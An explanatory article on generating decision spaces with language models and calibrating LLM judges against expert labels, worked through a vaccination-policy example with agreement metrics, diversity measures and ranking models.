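# Language models that generate and judge candidate answers, and how domain experts calibrate them

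## What it means to generate and judge a decision space

Generating and judging a decision space is a way of using language models on questions that have several defensible answers and no answer key. One model proposes many answers, and a second model, or the same one under different instructions, scores them. Experts in the field then score some of the same answers, and the system's operator adjusts the scoring model to bring its scores closer to theirs. Researchers have tried versions of this in law, medicine, education and AI safety. The scoring needs care because a model will produce a score for any answer, and that score means little until someone has compared it with the judgments of experts who can tell good answers from merely plausible ones.

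### One example from start to finish

Suppose a regional health agency wants more people to get their flu and COVID-19 vaccines. Its *decision space* is the set of measures it could reasonably consider, including text reminders, clinics in schools, free rides to the pharmacy, cash rewards, home visits, and many variants and combinations of these. The staff prompt a language model about the problem repeatedly, with varied instructions, until they have 400 distinct proposals. Each proposal is a *candidate*. The *generator* is the model together with its prompts and the procedure for sampling from it.

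Nobody at the agency has time to study 400 proposals, so a second model reads each one and marks it pass or fail, with a pass meaning "worth a closer look". A *verifier* is any person, program or model that scores, ranks or accepts candidates, and a *judge* is a verifier that is a language model. This judge uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria such as whether the proposal names the people it would reach and whether evidence supports the promised effect.

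The agency then draws 100 of the 400 candidates at random and pays vaccination specialists to mark them without seeing the judge's marks. Each recorded verdict is an *expert label*. If the judge passes proposals that the specialists reject, the staff can rewrite the rubric, raise the threshold for a pass or correct the scores statistically. They then rely on the corrected judge for the 300 candidates the specialists haven't read, which saves expert time.

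People followed this procedure long before they had language models to help. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes how the organisers of one vaccination trial asked roughly 100 behavioural scientists for ideas and received more than 30 designs. The organisers merged similar designs, asked the pharmacy chain Walmart what was feasible, forecast which would have the most effect and kept nine, which yielded 22 text messages. They tested the messages on nearly 700,000 patients. A model lowers the cost of generating designs and speeds up the first sift, but the field trial remains as slow and expensive as before, and most agencies will never run one.

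### Where the idea comes from

The decision space is older than language models and began as a piece of mathematics. In 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald set out a general theory of choosing under uncertainty, and a space of possible decisions was one of its basic parts. In the notation of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Decision function*, there is a set *D* of possible decisions, an observation *X*, and a rule *δ* that picks a decision from *D* for each thing one might observe. A loss function *L* states how bad each decision is when the true state of the world is *θ*. The risk of a rule is its expected loss:

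R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(X))]

In Wald's theory, a good decision rule keeps expected loss low. The theory assumes that the set of possible decisions, *D*, and the loss function, *L*, are given, but a health agency choosing among measures starts with neither. One can think of the generator as supplying *D* and the judge as a rough substitute for *L*. The judge cannot choose a good measure that the generator left out of *D*, and it may mistakenly prefer a worse measure to a good one that is in *D*. Researchers call the shortfall caused by the judge's errors the generation-verification gap.

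Decision analysis became the field that fills in *D* and *L* for real decisions. *Introduction to Decision Analysis*, the opening chapter of a handbook of the field, starts from a definition by Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who calls a decision an irrevocable allocation of resources. Howard's own survey, *Decision Analysis* (1988), recommends finding creative alternatives with a strategy-generation table. Each column lists the options for one part of the decision, and a strategy combines one option from every column. For the agency, the columns might be whom to contact first (four options), which channel to use (five) and what to offer (six). These three columns already give 120 strategies, many of them silly.

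Ralph Keeney, another decision analyst, advises in *Creativity in MS/OR* (1993) separating the generation of ideas from their evaluation and selection, which is the division between generator and judge. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney argues that values should come before alternatives, since alternatives matter only as means to them. For the agency, this means writing the rubric before reading the candidates, because a rubric written afterwards may reward whatever the model produced.

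Simon and Siebert tested whether a model could write down the values too. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, they asked GPT-4o Mini, a small model now well out of date, for the objectives behind six decisions that decision analysts had already studied in print. They scored the lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The median was 6.25 for being understandable and 2.75 for being complete. Keeney read two of the lists, both on evacuating large buildings, and said they were better than most individuals could write but not fit for a serious analysis. The other models they tried, also from 2025 or earlier, showed the same pattern. Stronger models may well do better, but incomplete lists are a problem for anyone who lets a model draft a rubric, because a clear and readable list doesn't show what it leaves out.

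### Questions with a mechanical check, and the rest

Some questions don't need a model to judge the answers or experts to calibrate it, because the answers can be checked automatically. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a program passes or fails its tests. With such a check, one can generate thousands of candidates and keep those that pass.

*FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, has two sets of questions. The Olympiad set has answers that a program can grade by matching a number, an expression or a short string. The Research set has open-ended tasks, which a judge (GPT-5) scores against a ten-point rubric, with seven points counting as success. *FrontierScience* notes that the easier an answer is to verify, the less open-ended the problem can usually be. Most practical work is open-ended. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a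 survey of rubrics, observes that training against automatic checks fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify the answers.

A rubric breaks one large judgement into smaller ones, and somebody still has to decide how to combine them. In *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that models must solve from supplied material, domain experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no items per task, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. An answer that met nine-tenths of its criteria would fail under this rule but pass under the seven-out-of-ten rule of *FrontierScience*. Which rule is better depends on how serious it is to miss an item, and judging that takes knowledge of the field as well as the answer.

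In vaccination, much of that knowledge is not visible in a candidate's text. *CPSTF Findings for Increasing Vaccination* lists 18 approaches reviewed by the Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US expert panel. The panel recommends 13 and finds insufficient evidence for the other five. Three of those five are education used alone, in clinics, across a community or for health-care providers. The panel does recommend community-based measures used in combination, based on strong evidence. A judge without this background, or a layperson, might well accept a polished candidate that proposes only a carefully planned information campaign.

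The agency can roughly check its answers by counting vaccinations, but the count arrives months after the decision. A simulation might provide an earlier check, but like any other verifier it would need checking itself. In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) built a society of 100 model-driven characters and exposed it to weak and strong forms of incentives, ambassador programmes and mandates. The characters' answers did not always fit their assigned demographic profiles, and Hou and colleagues say the results are not policy guidance. Their models are old and small, so the method may improve with newer, larger ones. For now, the agency's best available standard is its specialists, even though experts also disagree among themselves.

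### Measuring agreement: Cohen's kappa

Return to the 100 candidates that both the judge and the specialists have marked, treating the specialists' agreed verdict as a single expert. Suppose the marks fall out like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Expert fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two agree on 55 + 25 = 80 candidates, so raw agreement is 0.80. That flatters the judge. A judge that passed everything unread would agree with the expert 60 times out of 100. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would give:

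κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater passed candidates at random at their own overall pass rate. The expert passes 60% and the judge 70%, so by chance they would both pass a candidate with probability 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and both fail it with probability 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. Therefore p_e is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0.

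Whether a kappa of 0.57 is good depends on how often experts agree with one another on the same items (the human baseline). In creative writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a kappa of only about 0.6 between expert raters, so a judge at 0.57 would be close to the human baseline. In a field where specialists reach 0.9, it would be poor. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. This judge is lenient, because it passes 15 candidates that the expert rejects and rejects only five that the expert passes. Swapping those two figures would make the judge too strict but leave kappa at 0.57.

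Chance-corrected agreement can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly every item gets the same verdict. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three senior law students check whether a model's analyses of human rights cases contained each step of the legal test. The students gave the same answer 97% of the time, yet their chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters) was 0.14. Almost every step was present, so the students would have agreed almost as often by chance.

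Published gaps between raw agreement and kappa may also reflect how ties are treated, as well as chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance, but with two equally common verdicts, an agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.70. The treatment of ties probably accounts for much of the remaining drop, since the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie.

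For scores on a scale, analysts use a weighted kappa, which counts close but different scores as partial agreement. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. Simon and Siebert rated their lists separately, discussed them and then revised a few scores. Their final ratings gave a kappa of 0.73 when the penalty grew in proportion to the difference between scores, and 0.92 when it grew with the square of the difference.

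### Consistent, in agreement, and right

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same candidate. Consistency is the easiest property to measure and the least informative. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out in *The black box of AI assessment* that an AI marker could be perfectly consistent while measuring only the length of an essay. Norman and colleagues found real cases nearly as bad. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, repeated its verdicts with a reliability above 0.95. But when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

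Several judges can also agree with one another without being correct. Raina and colleagues asked three leading models to rate how thoroughly the legal analyses handled each step. Agreement among the models was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, compared with only 0.09 among the students. Each model's scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share a pattern of their own. That is plausible, but the correlations may be weak partly because the students gave nearly everything a high mark, which left little variation in their scores.

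*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sharper test. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit does not affect the relevant quality, and change it when a small edit does. Judges that did well on the first condition, averaging 0.945, scored 0.319 on the second. The agency could apply the same test by rewording a proposal without changing its content, then restoring the original wording and removing the one component that the evidence supports.

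A judge that agrees with experts is more useful than one that is only consistent, but it can still be wrong. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis et al., 2024) tested eight kinds of message on 3.66 million pharmacy patients who had already had their first course of COVID-19 vaccine. Behavioural scientists and laypeople both predicted that offering a free return ride to the pharmacy would beat the other reminders. Compared with no message, the plain reminder raised booster uptake within 30 days by 1.01 percentage points, and the reminder with a free ride raised it by 0.97. A judge that agreed perfectly with those scientists would have ranked the free ride first. Expert labels are the best standard available for most such questions, but an agency that can afford to test a few of the top candidates in the field should also do so.

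### The two meanings of calibration

Calibrating a judge usually means adjusting its verdicts to match those of experts, as the agency does with its 100 labels. Forecasters use the word more narrowly, for stated probabilities. In their sense, a judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the candidates it rates as 80% likely to be good turn out to be good.

The usual measure for stated probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared distance between each probability and what happened:

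Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The outcome oᵢ is 1 if candidate *i* was good and 0 if it was not. A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

The agency's table shows how the two meanings differ. A candidate is "good" here if the expert passes it. If the judge states every verdict with complete certainty, its 20 errors give a Brier score of 0.20. It could keep the same verdicts but give the candidates it passes a 79% chance of being good, since the expert passes 55 of those 70, and the ones it fails a 17% chance, since the expert passes 5 of those 30. Its score would then improve to about 0.16, while kappa would stay the same. A judge that gave every candidate 60%, the expert's overall pass rate, would score 0.24. It would be perfectly calibrated in the forecaster's sense but useless for choosing between proposals.

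## How models generate a range of candidate answers

The vaccination agency's first task is to get the good options onto its list of candidates. This is hard because a model can return 400 fluent proposals that contain only a dozen distinct ideas. The staff can sample the same prompt repeatedly, ask for a list, change the context between runs, or break the decision into parts and combine the settings for each part, but each of these methods misses some options.

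### Repeated sampling

Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt yields different answers on different runs. Suppose one answer in twenty proposes a particular good option, such as evening clinics at workplaces. If p is the chance that a single answer contains the option, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k samples contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

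With p = 0.05 and k = 50, the chance of missing the option every time is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so coverage is about 92%.

In practice p is often far smaller than expected, because most of a model's answers repeat a few ideas. If one idea takes up 95% of the answers and fifty others share the remaining 5% equally, each of the fifty has a p of 0.001. Fifty samples then have about a 5% chance of including any given one of them, and raising that chance to 92% would take more than 2,500 samples. Real models can be this skewed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the distribution the task called for.

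The formula also fails when the samples share a prompt that rules the option out. If evening clinics come up in half of the answers under one of ten wordings and never under the other nine, p averaged over wordings is still 0.05. But if the staff pick one wording at random and sample it 50 times, they have only a 10% chance of seeing the option. The main argument for varying the prompt is that picking a wording at random for each of the 50 samples brings the chance back to 92%.

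### Lists, roles and combinations

When a model writes a list, it generates each item with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting varied answers from recent models and found that a plain request for a list often beat published methods designed for this. One of those methods, verbalized sampling, asks for several answers along with their probabilities. Past a certain length, however, new list items are weak or redundant. Starting a second list in a separate run mostly brings back the problem of relying on randomness for variety, because the new list can open with the same ideas.

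Changing the context means asking the same question from different positions. The agency might prompt the model as a rural pharmacist, then as a school nurse, then as the parent of a child who hates needles. In Geng and colleagues' test on Claude Opus 4.8, persona prompts like these did better than the other published methods. The options they miss depend on which personas the agency chooses. An option that only a bus company would think of is unlikely to appear if no prompt uses that persona. A persona can also change the tone of a proposal without changing the idea.

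The fourth method is the strategy table from decision analysis, with a model filling in the columns. If the agency chooses four levers (whom to contact, by what channel, with what offer, and when) and three settings for each, a program can list all 81 combinations. These leave out any lever that nobody listed, such as paying clinics instead of patients. Fixed columns also leave out settings that only make sense after another choice. For example, once the agency has decided on schools, it could send a consent form home with the report card, but a general column of channels is unlikely to include that idea.

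Gacha Decoding, the method Geng and colleagues' paper is named after, addresses the problem of fixed columns. The model first names the decisions that will shape the answer. It lists several distinct options for the first decision, which it does well, and a random number generator outside the model picks one. The model then lists options for the second decision based on that pick, and the process repeats until it has a full plan to write up. On everyday open-ended questions, with 256 answers per question from Claude Opus 4.8, the method gave 7.1 times the diversity of repeated sampling. About 55 of its answers covered as wide a range as 256 from list prompts. When asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, the model wrote some stories in the second person, which it never did under any other method.

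Geng and colleagues counted only answers whose quality exceeded 95% of the average under repeated sampling, so the gain doesn't come from nonsense. However, a model judged the quality, and the tasks were chat, fiction, image captions and protein design. An agency would probably see a smaller gain, because vaccination policy probably has fewer good variants than fiction.

### Measuring the range of a set of answers

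The agency can count how many different options it has, though not how many it has missed. The usual procedure takes the answers one at a time and keeps each only if it isn't equivalent to one already kept. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small trained classifier, which agreed with human labels on whether two answers were equivalent 79% of the time on one test set and 88% on another. With error rates like these, any count of distinct ideas is approximate.

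The count also depends on how finely the staff group the proposals. A budget officer would consider a text reminder sent on Monday and one sent on Friday the same measure, but someone designing a trial would not. The staff should set the rule before counting, perhaps by treating two proposals as duplicates if they would need the same budget line and the same partners.

A count of groups ignores how unevenly the answers fall into them. Suppose 100 answers form ten groups of ten. Another 100 also form ten groups, but 91 are in one group and the other nine groups have one each. Entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the group of a randomly drawn answer, separates the two cases. It can be converted into an effective number of ideas, which is 10 for the even set and about 1.6 for the uneven one. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses entropy over groups of meanings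 to compare single answers, answers written from a brainstormed plan, and batches of up to 32 answers written in one context. The Vendi score, which Geng and colleagues used, is related to entropy but is calculated from the similarity between answers, so it needs no group boundaries.

Quality matters as well, since a model can produce variety by being bad. Liu and colleagues' measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach:

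diversity coverage = (sum of quality over distinct answers) / (maximum possible sum)

If the agency asks for 50 proposals and gets 20 distinct ones, each rated 5 out of 10, the score is 100/500, or 20%. Among 18 open models, one of the smallest, with a billion parameters, had the best average score on a set of real user questions, at 23.8%. Its answers were below average in quality, but about 43 of every 50 were distinct.

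To decide when to stop sampling, the staff can plot the number of distinct ideas against the number of samples and watch for the curve to flatten. The Good–Turing estimate provides a quick check. It uses the share of samples whose idea has appeared exactly once to approximate the chance that the next sample will contain a new idea. If 400 samples contain 12 ideas that appeared only once, that chance is about 3%, and more sampling is hardly worth the money. A flat curve only means that this model is producing few new ideas with this prompt, so it makes sense to change the prompt and see whether the curve climbs again.

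### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how similar models' answers to real questions are. Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from chatbot logs and selected 100. For the main results, 25 models answered each of these 50 times. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Min-p, a sampling method designed to add variety, helped somewhat, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

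Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between two models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their 1,250 answers fell into two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models.

Two answers to the same request share a subject and much of its vocabulary whatever they propose, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean they are "80% the same idea". Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different requests, and Jiang and colleagues say they only show the scale and are not a matched baseline. The river and weaver examples are more persuasive than the averages. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models alone are unlikely to have fixed the problem, since Geng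 and colleagues found that diversity under ordinary sampling stagnated or fell as models became more capable.

Adding a second model may therefore help the agency less than it hopes. When Liu and colleagues split 50 answers between the two best models, diversity coverage rose from 23.8% to 25.6% on one set of questions and fell from 47.0% to 45.6% on another. Choosing the best model for each question would have given 33.0% on the first set, but finding that model requires sampling all of them. A program trained to predict the best model from the question reached 26.3%.

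Similarity scores also can't show whether the missing ideas were worth having, which requires an outside standard. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used the papers that researchers went on to publish. Agents built on six language models searched the literature of four computer science fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The team compared these with 11,566 papers that people in those fields published in 2026. They split each document into five parts (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan), and a model judged which parts two documents shared, with rarer matches counting for more. They compared the human papers with one another in the same way to set the human baseline.

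On average, the proposals reached about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Some of that gap comes from sample size, because populations of 300 proposals were compared with fields of 1,136 to 5,188 papers, and a larger pool offers more chances of a match. Zhong and colleagues checked this by growing some populations to the size of the human field, up to 17 times their original size. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, much as one would expect if most new samples repeat old ones.

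The proposals matched the human papers' problems more often than their approaches. In code generation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with assigned topics matched 1.6% of the human papers' problems and 0.1% of their approaches, while the human papers matched one another on 25% of problems and 4% of approaches. Assigning topics and showing agents one another's work widened the range. In automated research, agents with a free choice worked on 36 distinct tasks, while agents with assigned topics and access to earlier proposals worked on 192, close to the 200 in the human papers. The latter agents also combined tasks and methods in more ways than the human papers did (3,441 against 2,871), but they matched barely more human ideas. Similarly, an agency that fills a table of 81 combinations could list every combination and still lack the detail that would make one of them work.

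Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents without being told which were written by humans. They gave proposals that matched no human paper 47 out of 100 for expected success, against 72 for unmatched human papers. This suggests, though not decisively, that the unmatched proposals were not good ideas that everyone had overlooked. The reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so the blinding was imperfect, and they may have scored proposals lower because they suspected a machine wrote them. None of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models might do better, but the two oldest of the six matched more human ideas than the four newer ones.

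### Systems that write the decision space down

The methods so far produce a pile of text. Some researchers have the model build an explicit structure, with the options, the considerations and the links between them laid out for a person to inspect. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, do this in four steps:

1. The model reads a description of the situation and fills in a table, with a row for each action, a column for each attribute that matters, and an entry for how each action fares.
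2. It gives each entry a weight under the stated constraints, and the system drops entries whose weight is below a cutoff.
3. It turns the remaining entries into numbers and writes a formula that adds them up for each action.
4. It picks the action with the highest total and explains the choice from the table.

On medical triage cases, GPT-4o chose the expected action 79% of the time with DecisionFlow and 69% with the best simple prompting method. On farming and stock-picking problems, its score rose from 40% to 71%. These are large gains on models that are now old. However, the farming and stock problems already listed two to seven options, so they test how well a model organises the options it is given and provide little evidence of whether it can find options itself.

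Three people checked 80 of DecisionFlow's cases step by step and found the weighting and filtering least reliable. In one case, the model skipped a crop forecast that it should have used. In another, it scored one strategy 1.26 and the other 1.17, then recommended the lower-scoring one. A table is useful because it makes such a mistake easier to spot than several paragraphs of prose, where a reader might miss it.

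*LAMDA* (short for "large language model as decision analyst") has a model draw an influence diagram, a standard tool of decision analysis. Lumina's *Simple influence diagram* describes the four building blocks: the situation, the decision, the chance events, and how much one values the outcome. Arrows show what influences what. In the agency's diagram, the decision might be which measure to fund, the chance events might be how severe the flu season is and how many people respond, and the value might be illnesses avoided per dollar. LAMDA prompts the model for each element, checks the result for errors and regenerates the parts that fail. On a new set of typical decision problems, it led to better decisions than the same kind of model working alone or reasoning step by step.

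The test of more interest to a public agency used discussions among groups of disease-control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. An extended version of *LAMDA* combined opinions from several sources into a diagram that people could review and refine. Here the experts supply the range of ideas and the model organises them. Given the evidence that models tend to produce similar ideas, this may be the better division of labour whenever experts are available.

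The most ambitious search of a decision space, in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), also started from people's ideas, in this case actions that members of the public had suggested against three harms of AI in the media. They had suggested 31 actions against political manipulation, such as having news publishers disclose their use of AI. Any subset of the 31 could be a policy, which makes 2^31, or about 2.1 billion, possible policies. The researchers, acting as an expert panel, ruled out nine actions as illegal or infeasible, but that still left about 4.2 million subsets, too many to assess one by one.

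They scored a policy P with three terms:

F(P) = αM − βC + γD

M is the estimated reduction in harm. To estimate it, one model rewrites three short stories about the harm as if the policy were in force, and a second model rates how severe and widespread the harm is before and after. C is the sum of the experts' cost ratings. D is the average of the public's ratings, each calculated by multiplying how strongly a person agrees with an action by the priority they give it. The policymaker chooses the weights α, β and γ.

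A genetic algorithm then searched for high-scoring policies. For political manipulation, it began by scoring about 200 random subsets. It drew pairs of subsets, favouring those with high scores, and usually swapped sections between them to make two new ones. It gave each action a 3% chance of switching in or out, carried the best three subsets forward unchanged, and repeated these steps until the scores stopped improving. The search doesn't always find the best policy, and repeated runs find different policies, which is useful for someone who wants a range. Two-thirds of the policies it found were unique.

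Averaged over the three harms, the choice of weights changed the recommendations a great deal:

| Weighting | Actions in the policy | Fall in severity (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Mostly harm reduction | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm and cost, no public ratings | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and public ratings, no cost | 7 | 1.73 |

The policies in the first row are very short partly because of the formula. Each action adds to the total cost, while the public's ratings are averaged, so an extra action also lowers the average rating unless it is more popular than those already chosen. Oddly, 11 actions reduce severity barely more than three do. The extra actions may add little, or the model that rewrites the stories may produce much the same improvement for any reasonable-looking policy. Only a check against real outcomes, or at least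 experts' estimates, could distinguish between these explanations.

The rating model's scores correlated with average public ratings at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for how widespread the harm was. But individual raters can differ widely from those averages. In an earlier and larger set of stories, they scarcely agreed with one another (a reliability of 0.07). Expert input mattered most for ruling out actions. When Barnett and colleagues gave cost no weight, which also switched off the experts' exclusions, 67% of the runs chose at least one action that the experts had called unworkable. A run took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180, which is cheap for a government. Barnett and colleagues present the results as a starting point for deliberation.

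### Objectives written by a model

In all of these systems, somebody has to specify what matters, whether as the columns of DecisionFlow's table, the value in LAMDA's diagram, or the terms in the genetic algorithm's score. The agency might let a model do this too. Simon and Siebert's test of GPT-4o Mini showed that model-written lists of objectives are easy to understand but incomplete. They also learned a good deal about why the lists fail.

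For each of the six decisions, the researchers tried both a one-sentence request and a longer prompt explaining what makes a good list. The objectives published in the original studies served as the benchmark, and one author from each study reviewed the scores. The generated objectives were mostly fine individually, with medians of 5 out of 7 for being measurable and for being something the decision could affect. The lists as a whole were poor, with medians of 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for being concise. Nearly all the lists had 20 objectives, yet those for evacuating large buildings left out the risk to rescuers.

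The most common fault was mixing ends with means. A fast response time in a self-driving car matters because it keeps people safe, so a list that includes both response time and safety counts the same thing twice. In the agency's rubric, listing "sends reminders promptly" alongside "raises vaccination" would give a proposal double credit for one benefit. The longer prompt included an explicit instruction to leave out means, but the model largely failed to follow it. Only 15 of 54 scores improved, most of them by half a point, and six got worse.

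Simon and Siebert improved the lists for two of the decisions by adding Keeney's suggestions for drawing out objectives to the prompt, then having the model revise its list after an expert critique. With both techniques, the lists shrank to six objectives, and the redundancy score, where higher is better, rose from 2 to 5 in one case and from 2.5 to 5 in the other. Completeness changed less, rising from 3 to 4 in the first case and falling from 5 to 4.5 in the second. An expert critique can help a model remove redundant objectives, but finding missing ones is harder, as it was for research approaches in IdeaTaste.

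People aren't a safe standard for generating a full range of candidates either. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that decision makers left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, a 2010 follow-up by the same three researchers, reports that people listed more objectives, of no worse quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about, or when someone warned them that their list was incomplete and challenged them to extend it.

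Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list of objectives first, so that the model's list doesn't anchor them, and then merge the two. In their worked example, on energy policy for a defence department, they combined nine human objectives with twelve from a model and kept nine. They then had the model reword those nine and cut the result to six by hand. They still had doubts about the six, noting that reducing the vulnerability of supply lines may be an end in itself for the people who run them but only a means to safety and military capability for senior leaders.

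## How models judge candidate answers, and their systematic errors

So far, the agency's judge has read the 400 candidates one at a time and marked each pass or fail. Judges can use several other formats, and the choice affects what the staff can do with the verdicts and which errors they need to watch for.

| Format | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | The question and one candidate | A number, or pass/fail |
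| Pairwise choice | The question and two candidates | A, B or a tie |
| Itemised rubric | One candidate and one criterion at a time | Pass or fail on each criterion |
| Trained reward model | The question and one candidate | A number, with no explanation |
| True/False probability | The question, one candidate, and a request to say whether it is good | A probability |

### Scores and pairwise choices

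A single score suits a first screening because it takes one call per candidate and the staff can set a threshold. It is poor at separating good candidates from slightly better ones, because scores bunch together. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, then score and rank all the answers. The weakest model's answers came near the bottom of most rankings but still earned about 66% of the available points.

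Pairwise choice forces the judge to distinguish between candidates. A typical prompt, such as the one in *TrustJudge* (2025), gives the judge a question and two answers and asks for a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or tie. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 190 for a shortlist of 20 candidates to 79,800 for 400. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether either candidate is good, so the agency would do best to use scores to make a shortlist and then compare the shortlisted candidates in pairs.

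The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise verdicts into a ranking. It gives each candidate a positive strength *s* and sets the chance that candidate *i* beats candidate *j* at

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose the judge compares school clinics (A), text reminders (B) and a poster campaign (C), with 15 runs for each pair. A beats B by 10 to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and A beats C by 12 to 3. To find the strengths, a program sets them all to 1 and then repeatedly updates each one:

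s_i ← W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (s_i + s_j)]

Here W_i is candidate *i*'s total wins and n_ij is the number of times *i* met *j*. A has 22 wins, B has 15 and C has 8, so the first round gives 1.47, 1.00 and 0.53. Further rounds settle at a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. With that ratio, A should beat B in 2/3 of runs, B should beat C in 2/3, and A should beat C in 4/5, which matches the results exactly.

The staff could have predicted the last result from the other two. A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, so A's odds against C are 4 to 1. The staff can therefore rank 20 proposals without comparing all 190 pairs.

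The model assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 10 to 5, every proposal would have 15 wins and the strengths would be equal. The staff would see a three-way tie even though the judge clearly prefers one proposal in each pair, perhaps because it weighs cost in one comparison and reach in another. They should therefore check the fitted strengths against the raw results. The model also gives infinite strength to a candidate that wins every comparison, so analysts usually add a fraction of a win to each side. An extended version of the model handles ties, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses it to rank chatbot answers that contain advertising.

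### Rubrics marked item by item

In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the judge marks an answer pass or fail on each of 15 criteria. It judges each criterion separately, without seeing the others, so it can't pass an answer on one criterion because the answer succeeded on another.

Judging the parts of an answer separately works well when the answer is good only if every part is. For example, one invalid step ruins a proof. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) first tried a single judge on whole proofs and found poor agreement with human labels on 80 examples. Five specialised judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step, reached an F1 score of 0.93 (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect).

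Rubric items work less well for a vaccination proposal than for a proof. A proposal for evening clinics, home visits and a telephone line could pass every item on staffing, reach and evidence. If all three services rely on the same twelve nurses, the plan will fail, but no single item covers that conflict. Items also miss whatever their writer didn't foresee, including an unusual idea that is better than anything the rubric describes. They also reward mentioning a point over treating it in depth. *KWBench*, for example, has its judge pass a criterion when the answer addresses its substance, even imperfectly.

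The agency could also have the judge give an overall verdict in addition to judging each item. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that a judge's overall verdict can depart from the rubric it is supposed to apply. A departure could be noise, or the judge may have noticed the problem with the nurses. The staff can use such disagreements to choose which proposals a specialist should read.

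### Reward models and probabilities

A reward model is a network trained to give better answers higher numbers. Its developers collect thousands of pairs in which people preferred one answer, and adjust the network so that its score *r* makes those preferences likely:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with each strength equal to e^r. Once trained, such a model can score huge numbers of answers with little compute, so it is well suited to training other models. The agency's 100 labels are far too few to train one from scratch. Such a model also gives no reasons, so a specialist can't see why a proposal scored badly. *Generative* reward models write an analysis before their verdict. According to *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), this often makes them more accurate.

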